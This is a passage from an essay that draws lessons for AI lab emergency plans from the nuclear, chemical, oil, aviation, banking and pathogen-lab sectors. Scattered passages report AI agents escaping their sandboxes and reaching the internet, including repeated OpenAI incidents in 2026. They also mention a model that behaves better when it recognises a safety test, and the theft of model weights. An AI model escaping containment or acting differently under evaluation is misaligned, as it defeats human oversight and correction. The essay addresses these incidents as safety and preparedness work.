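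Tabletop exercises also make technical work look easy. A player can say "we revoke the credentials" in three seconds, but OpenAI's responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping their agents on 19 July. After an exercise, engineers should carry out the most important steps on a harmless test run and time them. If revoking the credentials takes two hours, the next exercise should use that figure.

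The most damaging mistake is to find a problem and not fix it. In 2016 the British government rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, which showed that the country was not ready. When Covid-19 arrived more than three years later, the government had not carried out many of the exercise's recommendations. A lab should give each finding a named owner and a deadline, and someone outside the response team should check the fix. A month later, the lab can repeat the part of the exercise that failed, changing the details so that participants can't rely on memory.

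## Emergency plans in nuclear power, chemicals and oil

AI labs mostly choose for themselves which emergencies to plan for. In the United States, regulators tell nuclear plants, chemical plants and oil companies what to plan for, and can sometimes stop a company from operating if its plan is inadequate. These industries have also had disasters that tested their plans.

### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

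At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the problem and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the reactor core melted. Little radiation got out, but plant staff took almost three hours to declare an emergency. Counties that had planned to evacuate people within five miles had to draft plans for ten and then twenty miles during the accident.

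The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, tightened its emergency planning requirements in *Emergency Planning* (1980). Under the current rule, *Emergency plans* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC can't license a new reactor until it finds "reasonable assurance" that adequate measures can and will be taken to protect the public.

Operators sort emergencies into four classes. NRC's *Emergency Classification* bases these on the possible consequences and the response needed. A reactor normally has three barriers between its fuel and the public: the metal tubes that hold the fuel, the sealed cooling system and the containment building. The class often depends on how many of these barriers have failed. The table's definitions are based on the Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level*.

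| Class | Meaning | Typical state of the barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | No threat to the public, but staff should pay closer attention | All intact |
| Alert | Still no threat to the public, but emergency centres get staff as a precaution | The fuel tubes or the cooling system have failed or may fail |
| Site area emergency | Functions needed to control the accident have failed or probably will | Any two have failed or may fail |
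| General emergency | The public is in danger and will probably need protection | Two have failed, and the third has failed or may fail |

Operators can apply this scheme without knowing what caused the damage. According to the NRC, they have 15 minutes from the first indications to declare an emergency class, then another 15 minutes to notify the state and county. They must also notify the NRC within an hour. Operators notify local officials first because those officials may have to evacuate people immediately.

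False alarms seem manageable. US power reactors declared seven unusual events in 2020, and an NRC review found that two of those declarations would probably have been unnecessary under newer guidance.

The rule also creates two planning zones around each plant. Within about 10 miles, officials prepare to evacuate people, keep them indoors or give them potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. The NRC divides its maps of this zone into lettered wedges so officials can see which towns lie in the path of the radiation. Within about 50 miles, the main task is to keep people from consuming contaminated food or water. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, notes in *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* that state officials may extend protective measures beyond either zone.

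Every two years, plant staff and local authorities work through a simulated accident together. The NRC grades the plant, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) grades the state and local response, and the organisations must correct any deficiencies. The check before licensing is less demanding because FEMA mainly reviews the written plans.

### What Fukushima changed

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The emergency generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded generators, batteries and electrical switches. The tsunami was more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for. It left the six reactors with one usable generator, and three of the reactors melted down over the next few days.

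Japanese guidelines had told designers that they didn't need to consider a long loss of power, because somebody would soon repair the power lines or generators. That assumption is sensible for an ordinary breakdown, but a single disaster had wrecked the lines, the generators and many of the roads that repair crews needed. Planners make the same mistake if they treat a storage break-in and an alarm failure as independent when one stolen administrator account could cause both.

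The evacuation plan also covered too small an area. Japan's planning zone reached at most 10 kilometres from the plant, but within a day the government had ordered people within 20 kilometres to leave. The emergency command centre, about 5 kilometres away, had no filters to keep out radioactive material, and staff had to abandon it. More than 50 hospital patients and nursing-home residents died during or soon after the evacuation, from causes such as cold, dehydration and interrupted medical care.

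The US government advised Americans in Japan to leave the area within 50 miles of the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) sees a disconnect between this advice and the 10-mile emergency planning zone in the United States. In a *Petition for Rulemaking to Improve Emergency Planning Regulations* (2012), the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League and other groups asked the NRC to extend the 10-mile zone to 25 miles and the 50-mile zone to 100. The rule still sets the zones at about 10 and 50 miles.

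NRC's *Emergency Planning Zones* defends the smaller zones as "a strong starting point" for expanding the response if something extremely unlikely happens. That is partly convincing, since a county that has practised evacuating 10 miles already has the sirens, buses and telephone lists. But care for hospital patients is hard to improvise, as the deaths in Japan showed. A larger zone might have helped the hospitals just outside the old one most.

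Regulators changed their assumptions about electrical power. In 2012 the NRC ordered US plants to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool the reactors after any long blackout, whatever its cause. The industry set up two depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, to send more equipment to any plant within about a day. Japan created a new regulator and extended its main planning zone to 30 kilometres. The portable equipment is probably the better idea, because it will also help in a disaster nobody has thought of.

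### Bhopal and the prescribed chemical release

Late on 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. About 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped while most residents were asleep. Thousands of people died, though estimates differ widely. The plant had a cooling system, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it. But managers had switched off the cooling, workers had disconnected the flare for repairs, and the scrubber couldn't handle that much gas. No one had ever told the people living next to the plant what to do if gas escaped.

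A leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia the next year convinced many Americans that a similar accident could happen at home. In 1990 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate accident prevention at chemical plants, and the agency issued its main rule in 1996. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* require a company that holds more than a set amount of a listed chemical to analyse a worst-case scenario, most of which the EPA specifies. Most of these companies also have to analyse at least one likelier "alternative" scenario.

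| | Worst case | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The most that any single vessel or pipe holds | Whatever a likelier failure would release, such as a split hose |
| Speed | A toxic gas escapes over 10 minutes | Depends on the scenario |
| Weather | A wind of 1.5 metres per second and very stable air | Typical for the site |
| Safeguards that count | Only those that need no power or human action, such as walls | Alarms and automatic valves too, if they would survive the accident |

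The weather matters because a light wind dilutes the gas slowly. For a gas that mixes readily with air, the concentration at a given point downwind is roughly proportional to Q/u, where Q is the release rate and u is the wind speed. Suppose the worst case is a tank of 80 tonnes releasing 8 tonnes a minute into a wind of 1.5 metres per second. In an alternative scenario, a split hose might leak 50 kilograms a minute into a wind of 4.5 metres per second. The release rate is 160 times lower and the wind three times faster, so the concentration is about 480 times lower. Less stable air would reduce it further.

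The company works out how far the gas would travel before becoming too dilute to be dangerous, and estimates how many people live within that distance. A process gets the lightest regulation if its worst case can't reach the public, it has caused no serious harm off site for five years and the company has coordinated with local responders. The alternative scenario, such as a split hose, is more useful for practice because firefighters can do something about it.

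When a company calculates its worst case, it can't count on the kind of equipment that failed in Bhopal. For example, it can't report a smaller danger zone because it has a scrubber, since somebody might have switched the scrubber off.

Critics object that the worst case is artificial. Quest Consultants' *Defining Worst Case Releases for the EPA Risk Management Program* points out that the fixed ten-minute release time leaves out pressure, temperature and the size of the hole, which determine how fast gas escapes. But the rule's simplicity prevents companies from arguing endlessly about the size of a hypothetical hole and lets regulators compare plants.

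A more serious criticism is that the worst case involves only one vessel. EPA's *Air dispersion models and accounting for multiple vessels* confirms that companies needn't consider how one vessel's failure might affect the others. In 2018 an explosion at a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, about 150 feet from a tank of extremely toxic hydrofluoric acid, sent out debris that missed the tank. According to the consultancy Primatech, the EPA has asked whether counting everything stored in one place would better represent the worst case.

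A company can also analyse the chemicals on a regulator's list and overlook a dangerous one that isn't on it. A fertiliser business in West, Texas, had told the EPA that its worst case was a ten-minute leak of ammonia. In April 2013 a fire at the site set off ammonium nitrate, a different fertiliser that was not on the EPA's list, and the explosion killed 15 people.

### Are chemical plants safer now?

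Reported accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, while the number of registered facilities fell from 12,396 to 11,510, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The rate therefore fell from about 12 accidents per 1,000 facilities to about 7. If accidents happen at random, counts of this size typically vary by 10 or so from one year to the next, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 66.

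It's harder to say what caused the drop. The EPA cites the decline as a reason to withdraw many of the requirements it added in 2024, arguing that many plants already had successful prevention programmes. Former EPA staff disagree in the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). They point out that most of the 2024 requirements had not taken effect by 2023, so the figures can't show whether they would have helped. From 2014 to 2023, 335 accidents affected people or property outside the plant, and 177 facilities had more than one accident.

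The former staff are right about the timing, but the figures provide some evidence that the older programme, perhaps along with better technology, was working. They provide little evidence about emergency plans in particular, because a good plan limits the harm from an accident, which a count of accidents doesn't measure.

The EPA has struggled to tell whether individual safety measures work, even though its rules cover more than 11,000 facilities. In 2019 it dropped a requirement to study safer technology, partly because plants in New Jersey, which already had a similar rule, didn't have fewer accidents than plants elsewhere. It later decided that New Jersey's relevant industries had too few accidents to support any conclusion, with between zero and two a year.

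### Oil spills and BP's plan for the Gulf

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The industry's plan had promised clean-up equipment within five hours. Workers had unloaded the barge meant to carry it because the barge needed repairs, and the barge took about 14 hours to arrive.

The plan was also far too optimistic about the clean-up. The sociologist Lee Clarke describes its estimates in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, written during a later spill. In an example with 4,000 barrels, planners expected to skim 1,000 off the water and collect 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore, for a total of 62.5% of the oil spilled. Clarke would call 20% a success and writes that nobody had ever achieved it on open water.

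Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which requires companies to plan for a "worst-case discharge". For a tanker, this is the loss of its entire cargo in bad weather. For an offshore well, it is the largest foreseeable discharge in bad weather. They must also name someone with full authority to start the clean-up, and must arrange the necessary people and equipment in advance.

BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which the US government approved in 2009, seemed to meet this standard easily. Its worst case for an exploratory well was a spill of 250,000 barrels a day, and BP claimed that its contractors had equipment to recover nearly 500,000 a day. But the plan also discussed protecting walruses, which don't live in the Gulf, and listed as an expert a scientist who had died in 2005, which suggests that nobody had read it closely.

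On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out under the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed for 87 days, and the government estimated the total at 4.9 million barrels. That is about 56,000 barrels a day, less than a quarter of the worst case BP had planned for. Even so, skimmers recovered only about 3% of the oil, or roughly 147,000 barrels. BP had claimed that its contractors could recover more than three times that amount in a single day.

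Its planners had therefore imagined a big enough disaster but greatly overestimated how well the response would work. Equipment that collects thick oil on calm water collects far less when the oil is thin and scattered and the waves are high. Crews did better at the wellhead, where they captured about 17% of the oil, but they had to design and build much of the equipment during the spill.

### Fantasy documents

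Clarke had predicted this sort of failure. In his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*, he calls plans like these "fantasy documents". They promise things that nobody knows how to do, and their real function is to persuade outsiders that a dangerous activity is under control. The idea grew out of a research trip to Alaska after the Exxon Valdez spill, when he found that the town of Valdez had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

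Clarke usefully explains how honest people come to write such plans. Mauro F. Guillén's review of the book (2001) summarises his explanation as a search for likenesses, in which an organisation with no experience of an enormous disaster compares it to a smaller one that it handles well. Electric utilities, for example, based their plans for nuclear accidents on their plans for storms. Clarke writes that the Alaskan oil planners took what works for a small spill in sheltered water and applied it to a huge one with few changes. In 2010 he suspected that BP had made the same mistake with deep water. BP's first attempt to contain the leak gives this some support. The company lowered a steel dome over the leak, a method that had worked in shallow water, but ice-like crystals clogged the dome.

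Oil fits Clarke's theory best. The chemical rule fits it only partly, because the prescribed worst case is deliberately unflattering and companies don't have to claim that they could stop the release. Even so, the West plan contained no warning for firefighters about the material that killed them.

Nuclear power fits Clarke's argument less well. He doubts that anyone could evacuate Long Island, outside New York City, after a reactor accident. Suffolk County agreed, and in 1983 it refused to take part in planning for the new Shoreham plant there, so the owner wrote a plan without the county. The NRC eventually made this easier with a rule presuming that officials would generally follow a company's plan in a real emergency, even if they had refused to help write it, unless someone showed otherwise. That presumption is close to what Clarke means by fantasy. But the planning requirement did more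 than reassure people. It helped to close a finished plant worth billions of dollars, since Shoreham never went into commercial operation, largely because of the dispute over evacuation.

Guillén finds one weakness in the book, which is that Clarke wavers between arguing that fantasy documents have no effect and arguing that they make disasters worse by lowering people's guard. Guillén suspects that they make disasters worse, but thinks Clarke should have supported this better. A simpler argument that they make disasters worse comes from the Gulf spill. BP needed an approved plan to drill, so if the government had rejected the plan until someone demonstrated the recovery rates, BP would have had to wait, build better equipment or admit that it couldn't clean up a large spill.

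The usual reply to Clarke is that a plan is worth making even if it turns out to be wrong. FEMA's regulations describe the zones around nuclear plants as a way to develop "a significant response base". In December 1982, an explosion at a chemical plant in Taft, Louisiana, forced about 17,000 people to leave their homes. Local officials used the evacuation plan they had prepared for a nearby nuclear plant, so they already knew which roads to use and whom to call.

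This reply is right about contacts and equipment, provided they exist. In Alaska, the barge was out of service. The industry now keeps equipment for capping deepwater wells ready on the Gulf coast, which would have helped far more in 2010 than a better estimate of the flow. According to Guillén, Clarke himself accepts that realistic planning has reduced the harm from several disasters. A good way to test a plan is therefore to ask when somebody last did each thing it promises, and at what scale.

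Reviews after a disaster need the same test. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that "lessons learned" reports are often fantasies too, because organisations write them to prove they have done something. AI labs have already written several reviews. OpenAI's changes after the attack on Hugging Face included real engineering, such as better monitoring, but another agent still escaped in September 2026.

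An AI lab's most likely fantasy plan is one for stolen weights copied from a plan for stolen customer data. After an ordinary data breach, a company can remove much of the danger by resetting passwords and notifying customers. Neither step stops someone who has the weights from using them. A promise to "recover" a leaked model would be as empty as the Alaskan promise to collect 94% of the oil that reached the shore.

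### What AI labs could copy

A regulator could prescribe a worst case for leaks of model weights. It could require every large lab to assume that a thief tries to copy its most capable model and that nobody acts on any alarm. As under the chemical rule, only protections that work without anyone responding would count. A hardware limit on outgoing data would count, but it would only delay the theft, so the lab would have to explain what it would do once the thief had the whole model.

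In the alternative scenario, the lab could count its alarm and on-call engineer as safeguards. If the limit on transfer speed were tight enough, an engineer who cut the connection within a few hours would leave the thief with too little of the file to run the model. The lab would have to prove that the engineer can respond in time, perhaps with an unannounced test at night.

Every lab would analyse the same theft scenario, so none could choose an easy one, and a regulator could compare the results. Prescribed scenarios would not be enough, as the explosion in West shows, because any list will omit something. Labs would still need premortems and similar methods to look for what is missing.

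A lab could model its triggers for AI agents on the nuclear classes by counting the barriers an agent has crossed, such as its sandbox, the company's internal network and the boundary with the public internet. Under this scheme, OpenAI's staff would have declared a serious emergency in May 2026, when agents first reached the internet from closed tasks.

One of the NRC's categories of emergency is "loss of indication", in which operators can no longer read important instruments. The reactor may be running perfectly, but nobody can be sure. A lab is in a similar position if it learns that its model behaves better when it recognises a safety test, because the test results may not show how the model behaves the rest of the time. This finding alone might deserve only the lowest emergency class, or a higher one if customers already have the model.

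Nuclear plants also have much shorter reporting deadlines than AI labs. A reactor operator has 15 minutes to notify the county after declaring an emergency, while California usually gives a lab 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The comparison is a little unfair because the county notice is a warning, while the report to California is mostly a record. But labs have no general legal duty to warn people within minutes, when those people could still protect themselves.

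Outside grading should also work well for AI labs, as long as graders watch staff carry out parts of the plan as well as reading it. The US government approved BP's plan after reviewing it only on paper. A grader at an AI lab should ask an engineer to revoke a set of credentials and time how long it takes. The former EPA staff say that about 35 inspectors covered more than 11,000 chemical facilities in 2020, and that a new inspector usually needs at least two years of experience to work alone. Only a dozen or so companies train frontier models, so a team of 35 could visit each of them several times a year. Finding the inspectors would be harder, since most people with the right skills work for the labs.

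The 2024 rule requires chemical facilities to get an independent audit after one reportable accident. The EPA has proposed either dropping these audits or requiring them only after a second accident within five years. For AI labs, one serious incident should be enough to require an independent audit. OpenAI's agents escaped again within weeks of the company's own review, and an outside auditor might have found what its staff had missed.

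### What doesn't carry over

Engineers understand the physics of gas clouds, so they can calculate how far one will spread before it is too thin to be dangerous. A stolen AI model, however, works equally well at any distance, and nobody has an equation for estimating casualties from a model's test scores. A prescribed worst case for a lab could therefore specify what the thief gets and what the model can do, but any estimate of the harm would mostly be judgement.

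Another difference is that a thief or an AI agent may change course when defenders act, so a lab can't settle its whole response with one calculation beforehand. Chemical and nuclear plants do plan for saboteurs, but once a release has begun, its path depends on the weather.

A reactor and the communities around it stay in place, so the county can put up sirens, print maps and practise with the same bus company for 30 years. A lab's data centres are fixed too, which helps if someone needs to cut the power. But the people endangered by a stolen model could be anywhere, and they may not know the lab exists. The lab's closest equivalent to a reactor's 10-mile emergency zone is a list of organisations to warn after a theft. The lab has to update this list whenever a new model gains a dangerous ability, because the model could endanger organisations that the previous one did not.

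The other industries also have decades of accident records. At the chemical industry's 2023 rate of reportable accidents, a dozen frontier labs would have about one between them every 12 years, too few for a regulator to learn much from. Labs have far more incidents than that, though most have been minor so far. Regulators could ask for the same details that chemical companies include in their five-year accident histories, such as when each accident began, how long it lasted, what set it off, whether anyone called outside responders and what the company changed afterwards. Outsiders could then see whether the same fault keeps causing incidents, though not how likely a catastrophe is.

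## Emergency plans in aviation, banking and disease laboratories

Emergencies in aviation, banking and disease research in some ways resemble those at an AI lab more than an oil spill does. Pilots have to act before they know what has gone wrong. One bank's failure can start runs on other banks within days. A researcher can carry a dangerous pathogen out of a laboratory without anyone noticing, sometimes because the researcher is infected.

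### Checklists for pilots

Airline pilots handle most emergencies with a short checklist for the particular fault, such as an engine fire. They do the most urgent steps from memory, and then one pilot reads out the rest. Checklists spread after 1935, when a prototype Boeing bomber crashed because its crew forgot to release a lock on the controls.

On 19 July 1989, United Airlines Flight 232 was cruising over Iowa with 296 people aboard when a disk in its tail engine broke apart. The plane, a DC-10, relied on three separate hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, and the damage drained all three. The captain said in *The Crash of United Flight 232* (Haynes, 1991) that the odds of losing all three were supposed to be a billion to one. But all three systems had parts near the tail engine, so one broken disk could disable them all.

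The crew started the checklist for a failed engine, but the throttle they had to close wouldn't move, and neither would the lever for shutting off the fuel. Within about 20 seconds the copilot reported that he couldn't control the plane. It had lost all hydraulic power, and there was no checklist for that. The manufacturer, the airline and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had all considered such a failure too unlikely to need one, according to the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which the FAA (2022) has republished. The pilots steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines, with help from an instructor who happened to be a passenger. They reached the airport at Sioux City about 44 minutes after the engine failed, and crashed on landing.

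A checklist probably wouldn't have saved the plane. Experienced pilots attempted the same landing in a simulator for the NTSB, which concluded that crews could not learn to do it reliably. Haynes and the NTSB both gave some credit to United's training, which since 1980 had taught crews to pool their knowledge instead of waiting for the captain's orders. Haynes said that the four pilots had 103 years of flying experience between them but had never practised such a landing.

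Checklists can also fail for known faults. In 2009 a US Airways crew lost power in both engines shortly after leaving New York. Their checklist was written for engine failure at cruising altitude, and they had to land in the Hudson River before they could finish it.

A lab can write a checklist for revoking an agent's credentials or disconnecting a storage system, because engineers know how to do both whatever caused the alert. But it can't write one for a kind of failure that nobody has imagined, so it also needs people who are used to solving problems together, including junior staff who will say when the plan isn't working.

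Haynes said that the first step in any emergency is for somebody to fly the airplane, and recalled an airliner that flew into the Everglades while its whole crew was working on a fault. In a lab, one responder should likewise be responsible for limiting what the agents can do while the others look for the cause. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents made rapid progress while responders were still investigating.

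United also gave its cabin crew two checklists for an emergency landing, one for when they had more than ten minutes and a shorter one for when they had less. A lab could do the same, because the engineer on duty needs a few steps that fit on a card if somebody is copying the weights. But someone has to ask how much time is left to know which checklist to use. On Flight 232 the senior flight attendant didn't ask, because she thought the pilots were too busy, and her colleagues were still collecting meal trays when she learned that the briefing would have to be short. The NTSB found that this delay did not affect the passengers' safety.

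### How much the drill at Sioux City helped

US airports with airline service must have an emergency plan. They must also hold a full-scale drill every three years, according to the 185th Air Refueling Wing's *Mass causality exercise tests abilities and builds partnerships* (2015), which describes a drill at Sioux City. In an earlier drill, in 1987, the city's responders practiced for a large airliner crashing on a closed runway with 150 survivors. Flight 232 crashed on the same runway two years later.

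According to Haynes, the drill showed that the plan didn't involve enough of the surrounding communities. The airport was too small to need equipment for a plane the size of a DC-10, so it would have to borrow some. The director of emergency services brought neighbouring towns into the planning. After the real crash, 34 ambulances arrived from more than 28 agencies, some from 60 miles away, and within about 90 minutes every victim had left for a hospital. By comparison, an official in Orange County, California, told a symposium that moving 200 pretend victims in a well-rehearsed drill took three hours (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

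The drill does not deserve all the credit. Sioux City seems to have practised much more than the rules required. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described a decade of twice-yearly drills, including one earlier that year for an imaginary jet crash in a cornfield. *Sioux City Had Its Emergency Rescue Teams at Ready*, also in the Los Angeles Times, reported another drill two weeks before the crash. The responders were also lucky. They had about half an hour's warning and clear daylight. The city's two hospitals were changing shifts, so they had twice the usual staff, and 285 members of the Air National Guard were on duty at the airport.

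The injuries suggest a limit on how many lives the response could have saved. The NTSB counted 111 deaths and 185 survivors, one of whom died about a month later. Of the survivors, 138 had minor injuries or none, so quick medical treatment probably didn't save their lives. It could have mattered most for the 47 with serious injuries. Firefighters may have helped more people, because the NTSB believed their first heavy covering of foam made it easier for passengers to get out. But most passengers got out without assistance, and whether they could depended largely on where in the cabin they were sitting.

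Another 35 people died from smoke. The fire engines ran out of water within ten minutes of the crash, and the truck meant to refill them couldn't pump because a part in a hose had come loose. For about ten minutes nobody sprayed the fire, which then spread into the cabin. The NTSB couldn't tell whether firefighters would have reached more people if the truck had worked. Air Force staff at another base had found the same fault five months earlier, but the Air Force did not act on it until after the crash. No rule required airports to test their equipment at full flow.

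The drill exposed a shortage, and because somebody fixed it, extra help arrived when the city needed it. Nobody can say how many people would have died without that help. The Los Angeles Times article *Sioux City Crash Survivors Return to Face Their Fears* reports that more than 100 communities used the city's plan as a model, which shows that others admired the plan but not that it saved lives elsewhere.

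A lab can run the kind of full-flow test that the airport lacked. A tool that stops one test run in 35 seconds may behave quite differently when an engineer tries to stop 10,000 at once, so the lab should test it at that scale before an emergency. It should also tell other labs about any fault it finds in shared software. The half-hour warning is harder to reproduce, because a lab may discover a theft only after it is over.

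### Living wills for banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments wanted to be able to let a big bank fail without paying for its losses or letting it bring down others. Two kinds of plan, often called living wills, now cover the largest banks. A recovery plan describes how the bank would save itself, for example by selling a subsidiary. A resolution plan describes how the authorities would manage its failure, keeping its essential services running while investors bear the losses.

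Regulators also try to stop banks from planning only for trouble they would easily survive. Since 2010, Britain has required reverse stress tests, which start from the bank's failure. European guidelines recommend these tests as a starting point for choosing the scenarios in a recovery plan.

Many resolution plans rely on a "bail-in", which turns a bank's debts to investors into shares. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion. It owes $80 billion to depositors and $15 billion to bondholders, so the remaining $5 billion belongs to its shareholders. If it loses $8 billion, the shareholders lose everything and the bondholders lose $3 billion. The authorities then convert the other $12 billion of bonds into new shares. The bank now has assets of $92 billion and owes only the $80 billion to depositors, who have lost nothing.

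### The plan that Switzerland set aside

The authorities had a plan of this kind ready for Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, started intensive crisis talks with foreign authorities in the summer of 2022. That October, customers withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day. FINMA valued the bank twice and worked through the legal problems. On Saturday 18 March 2023, during a second run on the bank, it circulated nearly final documents.

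*2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, which sets international standards for resolution, describes what would have happened next. Shareholders would have lost everything, and more than 50 billion francs of debt would have become shares. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday under new managers, with capital equal to about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, several times what regulators normally require.

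Instead, on Sunday the Swiss government announced that a rival, UBS, would buy the bank. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs. Owners of a riskier type of bond, with a face value of about 16 billion francs, got nothing. The government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first 5 billion. It also used an emergency decree to deny both banks' shareholders a vote on the takeover.

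The authorities had several reasons for choosing a sale over the resolution plan. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, but customers were leaving because they no longer trusted it. A bail-in would have given the bank more capital, but might not have persuaded anyone to keep money there. Three American banks were also in trouble or had just failed, and Swiss officials feared that imposing such large losses on bondholders would spread the panic. A sale to UBS settled the bank's future before markets opened. FINMA regarded resolution as a last resort, and said it would have used the plan if the banks had not reached a deal that day.

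Critics could reply that this was just the kind of crisis the plan was for. The foreign authorities involved told the Financial Stability Board that they were confident it could work. Representatives of 13 large investors said that the market had expected a bail-in and saw Credit Suisse's troubles as specific to the bank. A Swiss expert group found that most of the people it interviewed considered the risk of a global financial crisis much smaller than the Swiss authorities did. According to Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management*, Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, pointed out that the merger overturned the expected order of losses, in which shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything.

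The merger worked in the short run. Customers kept dealing with the bank, and UBS gave up the government guarantee in August 2023 without having used it. But the rescue also made UBS, already a very large bank, even larger, and if it ever fails, Switzerland has no bigger bank to sell it to.

Nobody knows whether the plan would have worked. The Financial Stability Board concluded that its framework was sound because the Swiss had an "executable alternative". But the Board was judging its own framework, and US securities officials still saw legal obstacles to converting the bonds. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) emphasised that the review both defended the Swiss decision and exposed shortcomings. The Financial Stability Board (2023) later planned work for 2024 on international bail-ins and the speed of bank runs.

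A lab's leaders could easily set aside a containment plan for similar reasons. If the plan requires withdrawing the main model from every customer after a serious alert, the chief executive may decide at 3 a.m. that this would ruin the company, and improvise something milder. The Swiss plan contained only one main option, a bail-in, so officials who wanted a sale had to arrange it outside the plan. This is another reason for a lab to prepare milder measures as well as a shutdown. The lab should also ask its executives during an exercise whether they would really use the most expensive measure. If they wouldn't, it is better to learn before an emergency that the plan is a fantasy document.

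Switzerland's preparation was still useful. Officials had already designed the emergency loans a resolution would have needed, so the government could quickly introduce them to support the merger. Similarly, a lab that has prepared to shut down its model will know which customers need a fallback, even if it ends up restricting the model instead. The comparison does not apply to a weight leak, because a rival cannot take over the problem and a government loan cannot restore what the lab has lost.

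On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss of about $1.8 billion. The next day depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and they were about to withdraw another $100 billion, which together made up nearly three-quarters of its deposits at the end of 2022. Regulators had not classed it among the banks whose failure would threaten the whole system, and they had little planning to draw on. The panic threatened other banks mainly because they had similar customers and business models, and size mattered less. AI rules that reserve their strictest duties for companies with large revenues could repeat the regulators' mistake, because even a small testing contractor can cause trouble at several labs at once, as the incidents at Irregular showed.

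### Rules for dangerous pathogens

US laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola, must register with the government and keep a written response plan. eCFR's *Incident response* requires the plan to cover theft, loss, release, security breaches, power cuts and inventory errors. The plan must state who has authority over whom and list responders' home and work contact details. Laboratories with the highest-risk agents must also plan for alarm failures.

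Every pathogen laboratory must review its emergency plan and hold a drill at least once a year. It must also record what went wrong, what it did in response and which staff took part. OpenAI, by contrast, could choose to drop its promise of yearly drills.

The reporting rules are stricter than any that AI labs face. Guidance from APHIS/CDC, the two federal agencies that run the programme, defines a loss as a failure to account for an agent and counts any exposure of a worker as a release, even if nobody falls ill. Laboratories must report a theft, loss or release immediately and send a full form within seven days. For a theft or loss, they must give the estimated quantity, the time and place, and the police forces they have told, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule.

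These rules produce many reports of minor events. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, none of which led to illness, death or further spread. Laboratories also reported nine losses and no thefts. Eight of the losses were record-keeping problems, and in the ninth the laboratory recovered the missing material.

Reporting under the pathogen programme lets regulators see the small failures that might precede a large one, though critics could call it a lot of paperwork for very little harm. Under California's law, by contrast, a lab doesn't have to report stolen weights until someone has been hurt. A rule modelled on the pathogen programme would require a lab to call immediately whenever it can't account for a copy of its most dangerous model.

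### SARS infections in Beijing

Reporting rules work only if somebody notices the escape. In 2004, less than a year after the global SARS epidemic ended, the virus escaped from the National Institute of Virology in Beijing. A 26-year-old student who had worked there fell ill on 25 March. She travelled by train between Beijing and her home province of Anhui. A nurse who had treated her in Beijing fell ill in early April. Her mother, who had looked after her, died before the authorities announced a suspected case of SARS on 22 April, four weeks after the student's first symptoms.

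The response was fast once it began. The authorities closed the institute the next day, traced the patients' contacts and put nearly 1,000 people under observation. Nine people caught SARS, including a second researcher from the institute, and only the mother died. The World Health Organization declared the outbreak contained on 18 May.

Neither researcher was known to have worked with live SARS virus. Investigators suspected the infections came from a batch of virus that staff had treated with chemicals to kill it, then used in an ordinary laboratory without properly checking that the treatment had worked. An accurate inventory would not have prevented this, because staff could have known where the batch was and still wrongly believed it was safe.

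An AI lab could make a similar mistake with a model that has gone through training to remove a dangerous ability. If nobody checks that the training worked, staff may move the model to a less secure network because it is labeled safe. Before relaxing the model's protection, the lab should test it again and check whether a little retraining brings the ability back.

Doctors could have found the escape sooner if they had suspected SARS when a student from a virus institute had pneumonia. AI labs also depend on outsiders to notice some incidents, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Labs can help by telling cloud providers and model-sharing sites what to look for and whom to call. Contact tracing worked in Beijing because SARS usually spreads through close contact and takes days to make someone ill. A copied model would be harder to trace because it can reach another continent in hours and the people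 who receive it have good reason to hide.

### What an inventory can and can't show

An inventory lists what a laboratory holds and where. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Incident Response Plan* treats any error or omission in the written record, including a mislabelled vial, as a discrepancy. If the record lists 40 vials and the freezer holds 39, somebody has to explain the difference.

Safeguards that rely on an inventory fail if the material was never listed. In July 2014, workers clearing a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found vials of smallpox from the 1950s. Only two laboratories in the world, one in the United States and one in Russia, were supposed to have the virus. Tests found live virus in at least two of the vials. AI labs should search their storage for unlisted copies of model weights, such as an old backup or a researcher's compressed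 version.

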